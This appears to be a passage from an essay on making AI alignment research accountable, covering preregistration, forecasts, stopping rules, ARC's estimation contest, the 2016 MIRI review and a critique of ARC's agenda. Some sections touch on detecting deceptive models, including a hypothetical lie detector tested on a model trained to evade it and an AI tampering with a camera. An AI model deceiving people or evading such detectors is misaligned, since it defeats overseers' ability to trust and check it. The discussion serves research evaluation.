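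Other researchers would often need more detail than a one-line entry to avoid repeating a mistake. In a small test, *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) gave an AI research agent records of past failures in simulating waves. The agent solved all three new problems with these records, one with only records of successes, and none without records. Three problems are too few to establish much. The failure records also included advice about what to change, which a one-line entry would lack. A sensible compromise is to list every failure and write up the surprising ones that meet most of the conditions for an informative null.

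A list of failures is also easy to manipulate. Larch could combine three failures into one line or leave one out. If readers rewarded long lists, Larch could add trivial failures to look honest. Karl and colleagues worry about "fake failures" for this reason, and would encourage researchers to report failures without giving them extra credit for it. A funder with the group's proposal could check the list against the projects planned in it.

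Even a group that keeps some of its research secret could publish a list of its failed projects. It might write, "We stopped one project after four months and are withholding the details because they could be dangerous." Readers couldn't learn from the mistake, but they would know that the project had existed and hadn't worked.

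## What can a group commit to before it knows its results?

If Larch writes its list of failed projects in December, it already knows which failures would embarrass it. If it starts the list in January and writes a prediction beside each project, it will find it much harder to make the record look better later. Seven practices rely on such early commitment or on a permanent public record.

| Practice | What it mainly prevents | What it costs |
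|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Changing the question to fit the answer | A few days per experiment |
| Registered report, a paper that a journal accepts on its question and method before results exist | Leaving a null result in a drawer | Months of waiting for reviewers |
| Dated milestones | Years of "steady progress" | A temptation to choose easy targets |
| Stated probabilities | Confidence that nobody can score | Some donors, who may prefer a more confident rival |
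| Stopping rule | Carrying on because of sunk costs | Some good agendas, abandoned too early |
| Public list of every project started | Hiding failures | Minutes per project |
| Standing page of corrections | Old mistakes that readers go on believing | An hour or two per mistake, and more for critics to quote |

Almost all the measured evidence comes from psychology and medicine, and most of it concerns preregistration and registered reports.

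### Do psychologists report more failures when they commit first?

A psychologist who wants to publish a registered report sends the journal a question and a method. Reviewers can ask for changes while the study can still be changed. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the findings, whatever they are, as long as the psychologist follows it. When reviewers see the finished paper, they check only whether the psychologist followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* counts 295 journals that have adopted the format since 2013.

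*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Unpublished failures probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 hypotheses find support, and researchers publish 60% of those results and 20% of the others, roughly the rates Franco and colleagues found in their archive of survey experiments. Journals would print about 26 positive results and 11 negative ones, so 70% would be positive. To reach 96%, researchers could publish at most two of the 56 negative results, even if they published every positive one. Some of the remaining gap may come from researchers who try several analyses until one works, or who present a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as one they held from the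 start.

But the comparison can't show how much of the difference registered reports caused, because the papers weren't randomly assigned to a format. Psychologists often use registered reports to repeat findings they already doubt, which makes negative results more likely. Scheel and colleagues also found their ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and papers that use it may not be typical.

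Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years. The preregistered studies had larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated the sample size they needed in advance, but the studies didn't have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered work (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered.

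One reason for the difference may be that a psychologist can preregister a study, get a null result and never publish it. Van den Akker and colleagues looked only at published papers that had won a prize or a badge for preregistration, so they couldn't count unpublished studies. Preregistration also does little good unless somebody compares the plan with the paper. In The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports*, one researcher suggests that journals look for reviewers who will do this carefully. Another says that researchers with a null result should note it on the registration, even if they never write a full paper.

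Papers that commit to a plan before the results are known can still seem original to reviewers, though some researchers worry that they will be dull. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers reviewed pairs of papers drawn from 29 of these registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative. However, the people who choose this format may simply be more careful.

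A parapsychology journal introduced a version of this format in the mid-1970s. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compares 17 years of the journal's registered and unregistered papers. Parapsychology is useful for spotting bad research habits because, if telepathy doesn't exist, a fair test should find it only by chance. Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence that registration helped "circumstantial".

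Larch could post a plan for its next experiment in a few days. A registered report might take three months to get through review, and Larch would need other work in the meantime. It would make sense for Larch to preregister every large experiment and save registered reports for the one or two that could end the agenda.

### Heart trials and switched outcomes

Medicine has had public registries for longer. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers who register a main outcome there can't quietly replace it with a more flattering one. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%)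 published later.

The timing is consistent with an effect of registration, but other things changed over the four decades of these trials. Doctors got better at treating heart disease, for example, so a new drug had less room to improve on ordinary care. Comparing trials from before and after 2000 can't separate the effect of better care from that of registration.

Registration also doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had said they would measure. In 58 of them, the team found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. Outsiders can therefore catch switching if they have a dated plan to compare with the paper. COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces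 switching.

The journals published only 23 of the team's 58 letters. A research group that keeps its own corrections page doesn't need an editor to publish its corrections. Each entry needs the date, the original claim, what was wrong with it and who found the mistake. The original page needs a notice too, like the one Redwood added to its first post about the injury classifier.

An empty corrections page is hard to interpret, because the group may have made no mistakes or may not have looked for any. Larch could pay an outsider to check twenty random claims from its old reports each year and publish how many were wrong. If the outsider found two errors, readers could estimate that roughly a tenth of Larch's other claims are wrong, though twenty is a small sample.

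### Scher's registry of AI safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher suggested that researchers submit their plans to a public registry, ideally one linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish the results. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

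He then gave many reasons why it might not work:

- Someone would have to review the submissions to weed out badly executed projects, and the best reviewers might have better things to do.
- Some groups would keep their work private, and a registry needs many groups to take part.
- Researchers might all follow up the same registered projects, although a registry might also stop them from all trying the same bad idea.
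- If researchers left dangerous work out of an otherwise complete registry, a novice could find it by looking for the gaps.
- Nobody should have to publish a dangerous result just because they had registered the experiment.

Scher concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and its chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from respected researchers. No registry of this kind seems to have opened since. The ICBINB workshops provide part of what he wanted, but they don't commit to publishing a study until its results exist.

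Most of Scher's objections apply to a reviewed registry shared by the whole field. Larch can publish a dated list of projects on its own website, and archive each version, without anyone else's cooperation. The list should include projects that failed because Larch carried them out badly, since readers may learn little about lie detectors from them but a good deal about Larch. The list also gives readers the number of attempts. Larch would need a threshold, perhaps two person-weeks of work, to avoid listing every idea that somebody tried for an afternoon.

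### Deadlines and odds

A milestone with a date is easy to check, as Timaeus's plans for 2025 showed. But a missed deadline alone doesn't show whether the group was overconfident or took a sensible gamble. If Larch had given itself a 30% chance of success, a miss would have been more likely than not.

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − r)², where p is the stated probability and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the milestone fails and 0.49 if it succeeds, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

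The score also rewards honesty. If Larch really believes that the chance is q but announces p, it expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative of the expected Brier score with respect to the announced probability p is 2(p − q), which is zero when p equals q, the probability Larch believes. Larch therefore gets the best expected score by announcing what it believes. It still has a reason to exaggerate, because a grant is worth more to it than a good Brier score, but a funder can look up its score next time.

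Readers can learn very little from a single forecast. Suppose a group gives an 80% chance to each of ten milestones and reaches five. If those forecasts were accurate and the milestones were independent, it would reach five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the group is probably overconfident. A group should therefore forecast many small milestones as well as its main goal, including some it expects to miss.

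### When should a group stop?

In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) told subscribers that he was giving up on getting artificial agents to form groups with one another. He had felt for a while that he needed to change direction, but had been "very resistant" because he wanted to try more. Nobody can tell whether a stopping rule would have saved him some of that time or made him quit a month before a breakthrough.

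The numbers used earlier for Larch show the trade-off. The agenda starts with a 20% chance of being sound, and each project has a 60% chance of success if the agenda is sound and a 20% chance if it is not.

| Larch continues only if it gets | Sound agendas it would abandon | Unsound agendas it would abandon | Chance that a surviving agenda is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 3 projects | 6% | 51% | 32% |
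| At least 2 successes in 3 projects | 35% | 90% | 61% |
| At least 2 successes in 5 projects | 9% | 74% | 46% |
| At least 3 successes in 5 projects | 32% | 94% | 75% |

The best rule in the table depends on the funder's alternatives. A funder with twenty other promising agendas might want the strictest rule. If Larch is the only group working on lie detection, a one-in-three chance of abandoning a sound agenda would be too high, and a longer trial may be worth the money.

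Nobody seems to have measured whether rules for abandoning an agenda improve research. In psychology, a "stopping rule" sets when to stop collecting data in a single experiment, so that researchers can't keep adding participants until a result becomes significant. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which 43% of preregistered studies had such a rule, against 2% of the others. But ending data collection is a much smaller decision than closing a research programme.

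A group can also ignore its own rule. Larch can always find a reason why the third failure was special. If it makes an exception, it should at least explain why publicly, and preferably get the agreement of someone whose salary doesn't depend on the work continuing.

### ARC's 10% chance

The Alignment Research Center has come unusually close to making its theoretical work checkable. It says it used to have "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", but it adopted one in *Competing with sampling*, an update on its work in 2025.

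The benchmark is the goal of matching sampling, here for a network's average output. Averaging over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the outputs ÷ N

If the variance is 4 and N is 10,000, the typical error is √0.0004, or 0.02. ARC's method has to do at least as well in similar computing time. Reasoning from the network's structure could help with rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. Estimating its frequency by sampling whole catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ runs. But if we know that the failures are independent, we can estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

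ARC stated three test problems precisely and reported how far it had got:

- **Random half-spaces.** Given several random planes through a point, what is the chance that a random direction lies on the chosen side of all of them? ARC had a method that matched sampling in theory and in practice.
- **Networks with random weights.** ARC had a method that matched sampling in tests, and a sketch of a proof.
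- **Two-layer networks with a trained second layer.** ARC claimed "substantial progress" but no solution.

ARC also listed related problems it couldn't solve, which gives readers a baseline for the next report. It gave no odds, and no timetable beyond hoping to have the results ready to publish in the coming months. It has since posted general methods that grew out of the half-space work.

In ARC's June 2026 update, one of its researchers called the method for random networks a crown jewel of the approach. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC needs to identify that structure and use it in its estimates. He wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on real-world data or on what behaviour to aim for. It had mostly set aside its work on detecting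 when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and he couldn't explain how that would work. The update doesn't mention by name the trained two-layer problem from the year before.

This is more candid than most self-reports, and the remark about a red flag is almost a stopping rule. But he didn't say how long the failure would have to continue, or what ARC would do about it.

When Paul Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026, he put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%: finding explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, doing this for networks trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He also thought that if ARC's bet failed, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months (by February to August 2027).

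Christiano gave the 10% odds of success while recruiting a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of ARC's research. That was frank, but it needn't put candidates off, because he also called working there an exceptional opportunity and estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. A candidate who believes this will care more about the 0.4 percentage points than about the 90% chance of failure, and nobody will ever be able to check whether the 0.4 is right. He was similarly modest in public. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, from October, he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

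The main problem with the 10% is that it has no date. ARC has to succeed before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and nobody knows when that will be. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in November that there might be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose ARC has a 2% chance of success if it gets only that year. It must then have a 14% chance if it gets longer, since ⅓ × 2% + ⅔ × 14% = 10%. A reader who sees no success by late 2027 would need both figures, not just the average, to judge whether ARC is behind.

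"Significant probability" is also vague enough to matter. Let s be the chance that a doomed agenda reveals itself by August 2027, and suppose that ARC would promptly say so. If ARC hasn't announced a failure by then, the chance of eventual success becomes

0.1 ÷ [0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s)]

That is 14% if s is 30%, 18% if s is 50% and 27% if s is 70%. Readers who disagree about what "significant" means could therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same silence.

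A checkable version might look like this. The numbers are invented, and ARC's researchers could choose much better ones.

| Part of the forecast | What ARC or Christiano has said | What a checkable version could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Find explanations for trained networks | An outsider trains 100 two-layer networks. ARC's average squared error is no larger than that of 10,000 random samples. |
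| Cost | Efficiently | Finding each explanation takes at most twice the computing used for training, and each estimate takes no longer than the sampling. |
| Method | Mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined | Two outside mathematicians confirm that no step assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. |
| Odds of success | About 10% for the most ambitious goals | 30% for this test by 31 August 2027, and 10% for a small language model with real text by 31 August 2029. |
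| Odds of learning about failure | A significant probability within 6 to 12 months | A 40% chance that ARC announces by 31 August 2027 that its current approach has failed. |
| Consequence | None stated | If ARC fails the test, it publishes new odds within a month and moves half its researchers to a different approach. |

The table limits compute because ARC's formal statements ignore constant factors, so a method could satisfy them and still run a thousand times slower than sampling. ARC acknowledged in 2025 that a solution to the trained two-layer problem might well be slower in practice. Its 2025 update also includes a version of the principle in which finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network, so the first two rows mostly add numbers to goals ARC already has.

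Passing this test would support ARC's hypothesis that it is feasible to find explanations of trained networks. But a two-layer network is far simpler than a frontier model, and ARC's public contest uses random networks rather than trained ones.

### Can anyone preregister a theory?

A theorist might object that advance commitments suit experiments with a clear yes or no result. In theoretical research, finding the right question can be most of the work. ARC couldn't have registered its sampling benchmark in 2022 because it hadn't thought of the benchmark yet, and a firm plan from that year might have kept it working on something worse.

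ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where revising a principle was better than keeping it for the sake of consistency. In the first version, every network was supposed to have a short explanation that an algorithm could use to estimate the network's average output as well as sampling can. ARC noticed that the explanation could simply state the answer, which would make the principle true but useless. It changed the principle to require good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list all the answers.

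Theorists can write down what they expect even when they can't predict which theorem will matter. A researcher can say, "I think there is a 40% chance that we will have solved a trained two-layer case by June." If the team is working on something else by June, the forecast still counts as a miss, and the researcher adds a dated note explaining why the new problem is better. A note on ARC's change of principle would need only three lines, giving the old statement, the flaw and the new statement.

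The dates in the log help readers judge whether a group changed its plan because of its results. If Larch drops a target in March, before it has any data, it has probably had a better idea. If it drops the target in September, a week after the detector failed, readers have more reason to be suspicious. Without a log, both changes look the same in the annual report.

Theorists' forecasts may be little better than guesses. Donors would benefit from knowing that too, because they now have to decide how much to trust a theorist's hopes without any record of how earlier ones turned out. A greater danger is that researchers will choose problems they can finish by the deadline. A group can reduce this risk by including long shots and by reporting its overall forecasting score instead of the share of milestones it reached, since missing a milestone it gave a 10% chance barely hurts that score.

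For exploratory work, a stopping rule can also trigger a review instead of automatically ending the project. ARC might say that if it hasn't solved any non-trivial example of identifying structure in 18 months, it will ask three sceptical mathematicians whether to continue, and publish their answer.

### A model report

If Larch followed all this advice, its report on its second year might look like this. Larch posted the forecasts in January 2027, before it started the projects. The first two projects used the test with 100 pairs of statements, in which 59 or more correct answers are unlikely to come from guessing.

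**Larch: annual report for 2027**

Projects started: five. Forecasts met: two.

| Project | Forecast in January | Result | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on a model ten times larger | 35%: finds at least 80 of 100 requested lies | Missed. It found 56. The positive control worked. | 45 |
| Detector on lies nobody requested | 20%: beats guessing | Missed. It found 52. The positive control worked. | 50 |
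| Why did four of our first six models fail? | 60%: explains at least two | Met. A faulty dataset explains two. We can't explain the others. | 35 |
| Detector on a model trained to evade it | 30%: still beats guessing | Missed. We stopped early because of faulty software, so this tells us nothing about the detector. | 6 |
| New version of our software library | 90%: released by 30 June | Met. | 14 |

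| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Other time | 22 person-weeks on grant applications, 12 on talks and administration. |
| Forecasting record | Average Brier score 0.08. Five forecasts are too few to show that we are good at this. |
| What we claim | We produced one paper and one library. Our hypothesis looks weaker than it did a year ago. We have no evidence that we have brought alignment closer. |
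| Chance that the agenda will work | Our four estimates in January were 5%, 10%, 10% and 35%. They are now 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%. |
| Changes of plan | 11 March, before any results: we dropped lies about opinions from the second project because our labellers couldn't agree on them. 9 September, after the software failed: we stopped the fourth project. |
| Stopping rule, set in January | We will abandon the agenda if the detector can't beat guessing on unrequested lies in two separate tests by the end of 2028. It has failed one. |
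| Forecasts for 2028 | We will finish the second test by 30 June (85%). The detector will beat guessing (10%). We will have abandoned this agenda by 31 December (75%). |
| Corrections | In May we wrote that our library "detects deception". It detects some lies that we asked a model to tell. A reader noticed, and we have corrected the page. |
| Withheld | Nothing. |
| Our interest | We have five months of runway and are asking for $600,000, so we gain if this report impresses you. |

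## What can funders, reviewers and critics check from outside?

Larch could keep every commitment in its model report and still be working on the wrong question, because it chose the forecasts, the tests and the stopping rule itself. An outsider can ask whether 100 requested lies are a sensible test of a lie detector, and whether a detector that passed would matter. People who know enough to answer and have no stake in the answer are hard to find.

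| Check | Independence | Expertise | Cost | How a group could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review for a funder | High for outside academics, lower for advisers from the field | Academics can judge the mathematics better than its relevance | Well over 100 hours | Submit only its best work |
| Journal review | Moderate, since reviewers may know the authors | High | Fees and some delay | Submit only successes |
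| Public contest | High for the scoring, low for the choice of task | Anyone with a better method can enter | Prizes and months of organising | Choose a task that suits its own method |
| Critique by a former insider | Moderate | Very high at first, then out of date | Months of the critic's time | Reply that the agenda has moved on |
| Funder's reporting rules | High if the funder doesn't mind bad news | Little needed | Small, except for tiny groups | Fill in the form without saying much |

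### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving then called itself, was considering a large grant to MIRI. MIRI's main agenda at the time, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The funder found the work especially hard to evaluate, so it organised a review:

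1. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. The funder asked it to favour newer staff, partly to see what another hire might contribute and partly to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have worked on.
2. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four results that existed in writing. Besides Christiano, the advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.
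3. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the same work anonymously.
4. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand whether the agenda was relevant to making AI safer.
5. Staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

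The outside academics helped to judge MIRI's progress, while the advisers also judged whether its agenda mattered. Both groups considered most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

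A funder can't easily tell whether an adviser is optimistic about a group because he understands the problem better than other advisers or because he shares more of the group's assumptions. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI, its most optimistic adviser was Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others, but he might also have shared more of MIRI's assumptions. It thought any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and the top figure would have let MIRI expand as fast as possible. It gave $500,000 for one year, partly because of MIRI's early work on defining the alignment problem and partly because Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment.

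### How much should an unimpressed reviewer count?

MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable but was more confident than the reviewers about two of the papers, because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that its explanations might have been weak, or that nobody could have seen the papers' importance from the papers alone.

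If MIRI's prediction was right, an unimpressed review would be only weak evidence against its progress. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that a hurried reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 95% of the time if it hasn't. An unimpressed review would then lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 46%.

- One unimpressed reviewer lowers the chance of substantial progress from 50% to 46%.
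- Five unimpressed reviewers, if they judge independently, lower it to 30%.
- A sixth reviewer who is impressed raises it again, to 63%.

With these invented numbers, a good review is much stronger evidence than a bad one. Something similar happened the next year, when Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The anonymous academics hadn't seen that result, so the review was not just a sixth opinion on the same papers.

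After weighing its advisers' opinions, the funder still doubted the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded other groups in the field. An outsider would have been wrong to take the much larger grant as a sign that the funder was now convinced of the research's value.

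Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new research private, so outside academics could no longer have checked it in the same way. The later failure of that private research doesn't vindicate the 2016 reviewers, because they had assessed a different agenda.

The 2016 review was unusually thorough and open. The funder published the anonymous reviews of the finished papers and explained its reasons at length, though MIRI saw the explanation before publication. But the reviewers read results that MIRI considered its best, and they couldn't say how many other projects had failed.

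### A journal for alignment research

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed alignment journal in early 2026. They want it to publish theoretical and conceptual work, and experiments that inform that work, because machine learning conferences often have no place for such papers.

Unlike most journals, this one plans to pay its reviewers and name them. Reviewers of an accepted paper will also write a short guide to it, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what its limits are. That could help counter favourable framing, because someone other than the author would write the first thing many readers see. The editors hope to use language models for chores such as finding reviewers and flagging checkable errors, and eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

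Philanthropists are paying for the journal, and one editor said it had enough money for its first year. This editor thought the risk of bias from taking AI companies' money would outweigh the benefit, but would consider personal donations from the companies' employees. The editors expected to open for submissions in April at the earliest, so the journal is too new to judge by what it has published.

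The journal's stated scope doesn't exclude negative results, since the test is whether a paper deepens understanding. But the journal won't publish replications of experiments at first. When a reader asked whether it would accept registered reports, an editor thought this a low priority. The editor expected publication bias to be less of a problem in theoretical work than in psychology or economics, and invited evidence to the contrary.

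The editor may be right that theorists have fewer ways to produce a false positive, since a reviewer can check a proof. But theorists can still leave out failures. Someone who spends six months trying to prove a conjecture and gives up usually publishes nothing, and a colleague may then lose six months on the same conjecture.

The journal's reviewers will also come from a small field. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about one of its papers, ARC thanks Riedel and Geoffrey Irving for their comments. Riedel is one of the journal's managing editors, and Irving, the chief scientist at UK AISI, sits on its advisory board. Asking them was not improper, and both are good people to ask. But if ARC submitted similar work to the journal, the editors would have to look beyond them for a reviewer who was new to it.

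Naming reviewers lets readers check whether a reviewer has worked with the authors or shares a funder with them. It may also make reviewers gentler with someone who could assess their next grant application. An editor could keep reviewers anonymous to the public and still disclose these connections.

The journal plans to report its turnaround times, its reviewers' workload and how satisfied authors are. None of these would show whether the reviews were good. An editor could learn more by sending a few papers to a second set of reviewers and publishing how often the two sets disagreed.

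### ARC's contest

A contest relies less on reviewers' opinions. In 2026 ARC invited anyone to test part of its bet that studying a neural network's structure can beat sampling, which means running the network many times. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the competition company AIcrowd, entrants write a program that receives the weights of a network and must estimate

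E[M(X)], the average output of the network M when its inputs X are random draws from a standard normal distribution.

The weights are random too, so the network hasn't learned anything. The score depends mainly on the squared error, and each program has a fixed computing budget. The obvious alternative is to spend the whole budget on sampling.

A single neuron shows how structure can help. Suppose it outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.006.

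Deeper networks are harder because after the first layer the signals no longer follow a normal distribution. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, summarizes each layer's signals, including their averages, spread and skew, and uses that summary to calculate the next layer's. The summaries are incomplete, so errors can build up over many layers. ARC reports that its method beats sampling on wide networks without running the network, but acknowledged when it announced the contest that the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

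| Round | Width and hidden layers | Prizes | Best-performing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 wide, 8 deep | None | Apparently variants of ARC's method, combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 deep | $50,000 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 deep | $100,000 | Submissions due by 17 October 2026 |

ARC had expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. The Phase 1 leaders used it, but they led only on a public scoreboard. For the final ranking, AIcrowd planned to rerun each team's chosen program on networks that no entrant had seen, which should expose programs that had merely adapted to the public networks.

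*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant compiled with help from a language model, partly explains what went wrong with ARC's approach. A simple method related to ARC's had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from a version that also tracks skew fell from 46-fold in four-layer networks to 1.3-fold in 32-layer networks.

The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to describe. One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 scored submissions did better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The leaders' errors were around a hundred times smaller than the best published ones, and none of the leaders had explained their methods. In the survey's words, "score prizes reward silence". ARC also offers prizes for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, but it awards these at its own discretion. ARC says in its *Algorithmic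 contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

After Phase 1, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* openly says this was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Changing a test after an unwelcome result is a warning sign that a group is protecting its agenda. ARC has a fairly good defence here, because it had said from the start that the networks would probably change, and it had made Phase 1 much harder for its own method by going from 8 layers to 32. Still, if a method like ARC's wins Phase 2, a fair report would also give the Phase 1 result.

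### What would a win for ARC show?

ARC plans to handle random networks first, and then to work out how to adapt its estimates after each step of training. The contest tests only the first part of that plan. A win for a method like ARC's would support the belief that ARC calls the matching sampling principle, but only for random networks of a particular size. It wouldn't show that the rest of the plan is possible.

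A loss would count against the first step but wouldn't settle it, because the contest compares the methods people found in a few months, and a better one may exist. A series of losses on deeper networks, with large prizes on offer, would make that less likely. Someone at ARC, replying to a question about the contest, wrote that if adequate methods for random networks don't exist, "we want to learn sooner and give up on the project". The contest would be a stronger check if ARC had said what result would make it give up.

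### David Matolcsi's objections

A contest can't test the parts of a plan that nobody has turned into a well-defined problem. To judge those parts, readers need someone who understands the plan and doubts it. David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. While there he volunteered to explain its agenda to the public, but he never felt he could present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. After leaving, he wrote a series of posts, and by then he was very sceptical.

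ARC hoped to explain any behaviour of a neural network in mathematical language, and to use such explanations to notice when a model was deceiving people. Matolcsi's main objection was that it was unclear how ARC could decide which patterns to accept without explanation. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so ARC has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the data. ARC mustn't accept "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" in the same way, because a deceptive model would fit that pattern too.

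Three further problems followed from this:

- **Wasted effort.** A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations might spend its whole computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.
- **Facts outside the model.** If a model uses the internet to answer questions, a full explanation of its success has to include what is on the internet.
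- **Explanation by goals.** People explain food in a shop by saying that competent staff want to stock the shelves. If ARC's method may explain a camera's picture of a safe diamond by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show one, it can't distinguish an AI that guards the diamond from one that tampers with the camera.

Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan a much lower chance of working than ARC's staff did. He still thought the research might produce a useful technique, and he gave ARC credit for having a plan, which he thought most interpretability researchers don't have.

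ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the posts and featured them on its own blog. One of its researchers replied that the posts described the plan and its obstacles well, but hoped that a more modest version could avoid the problem of brute facts. Matolcsi doubted that it could. After discussing the question with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right for any realistic use in alignment, but still thought ARC should mostly solve the other problems first.

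Christiano, who had announced in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months on its research, replied in 2026 that ARC no longer treats any fact about pure computation as having no explanation. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside the network and to accept without explanation only simple facts about the outside data, such as "Obama" following "Barack". He said ARC also no longer needs to decide in advance which behaviours are worth explaining. He acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. But he thought it also made the claims more falsifiable, because ARC can't excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by calling it a quirk of the data.

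Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. In its June 2026 update, ARC had already said that much of what it now considers central doesn't appear in Matolcsi's posts. Going out of date like this is a general weakness of criticism by former insiders. Matolcsi needed more than a year inside ARC to understand the plan as well as he did, and ARC revised it within about 18 months of his departure. Only another insider could say with much confidence whether the new version resolves his criticisms.

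The exchange still revealed more about ARC than most self-reports would. A researcher publicly changed position on a central question, and the new executive director had to explain which assumptions ARC had dropped. Matolcsi signed his name, unlike the pseudonymous critics of Redwood and Conjecture, and ARC later listed him among the contributors to another research post. But he had his former employer's support and a job at the European AI Office when he wrote. A former employee who needed a reference from the group, or a grant from its funder, might have been more careful.

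### What could funders change?

Funders decide what a report has to contain and what happens to a group that reports bad news, so they can do more than other outsiders to change the incentives. They could start by making grants longer. A one-year grant leaves Larch about six months to produce results, while a three-year grant on the same terms leaves it about 30 months, enough to try the risky project and recover if it fails. But a funder that commits for three years pays $1.8 million instead of $600,000 before it can stop funding an unsound agenda.

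Long grants also reduce the pressure to report anything. MIRI's three-year grant of 2017 coincided with most of its private research. A funder could commit money for three years but require a public report each year.

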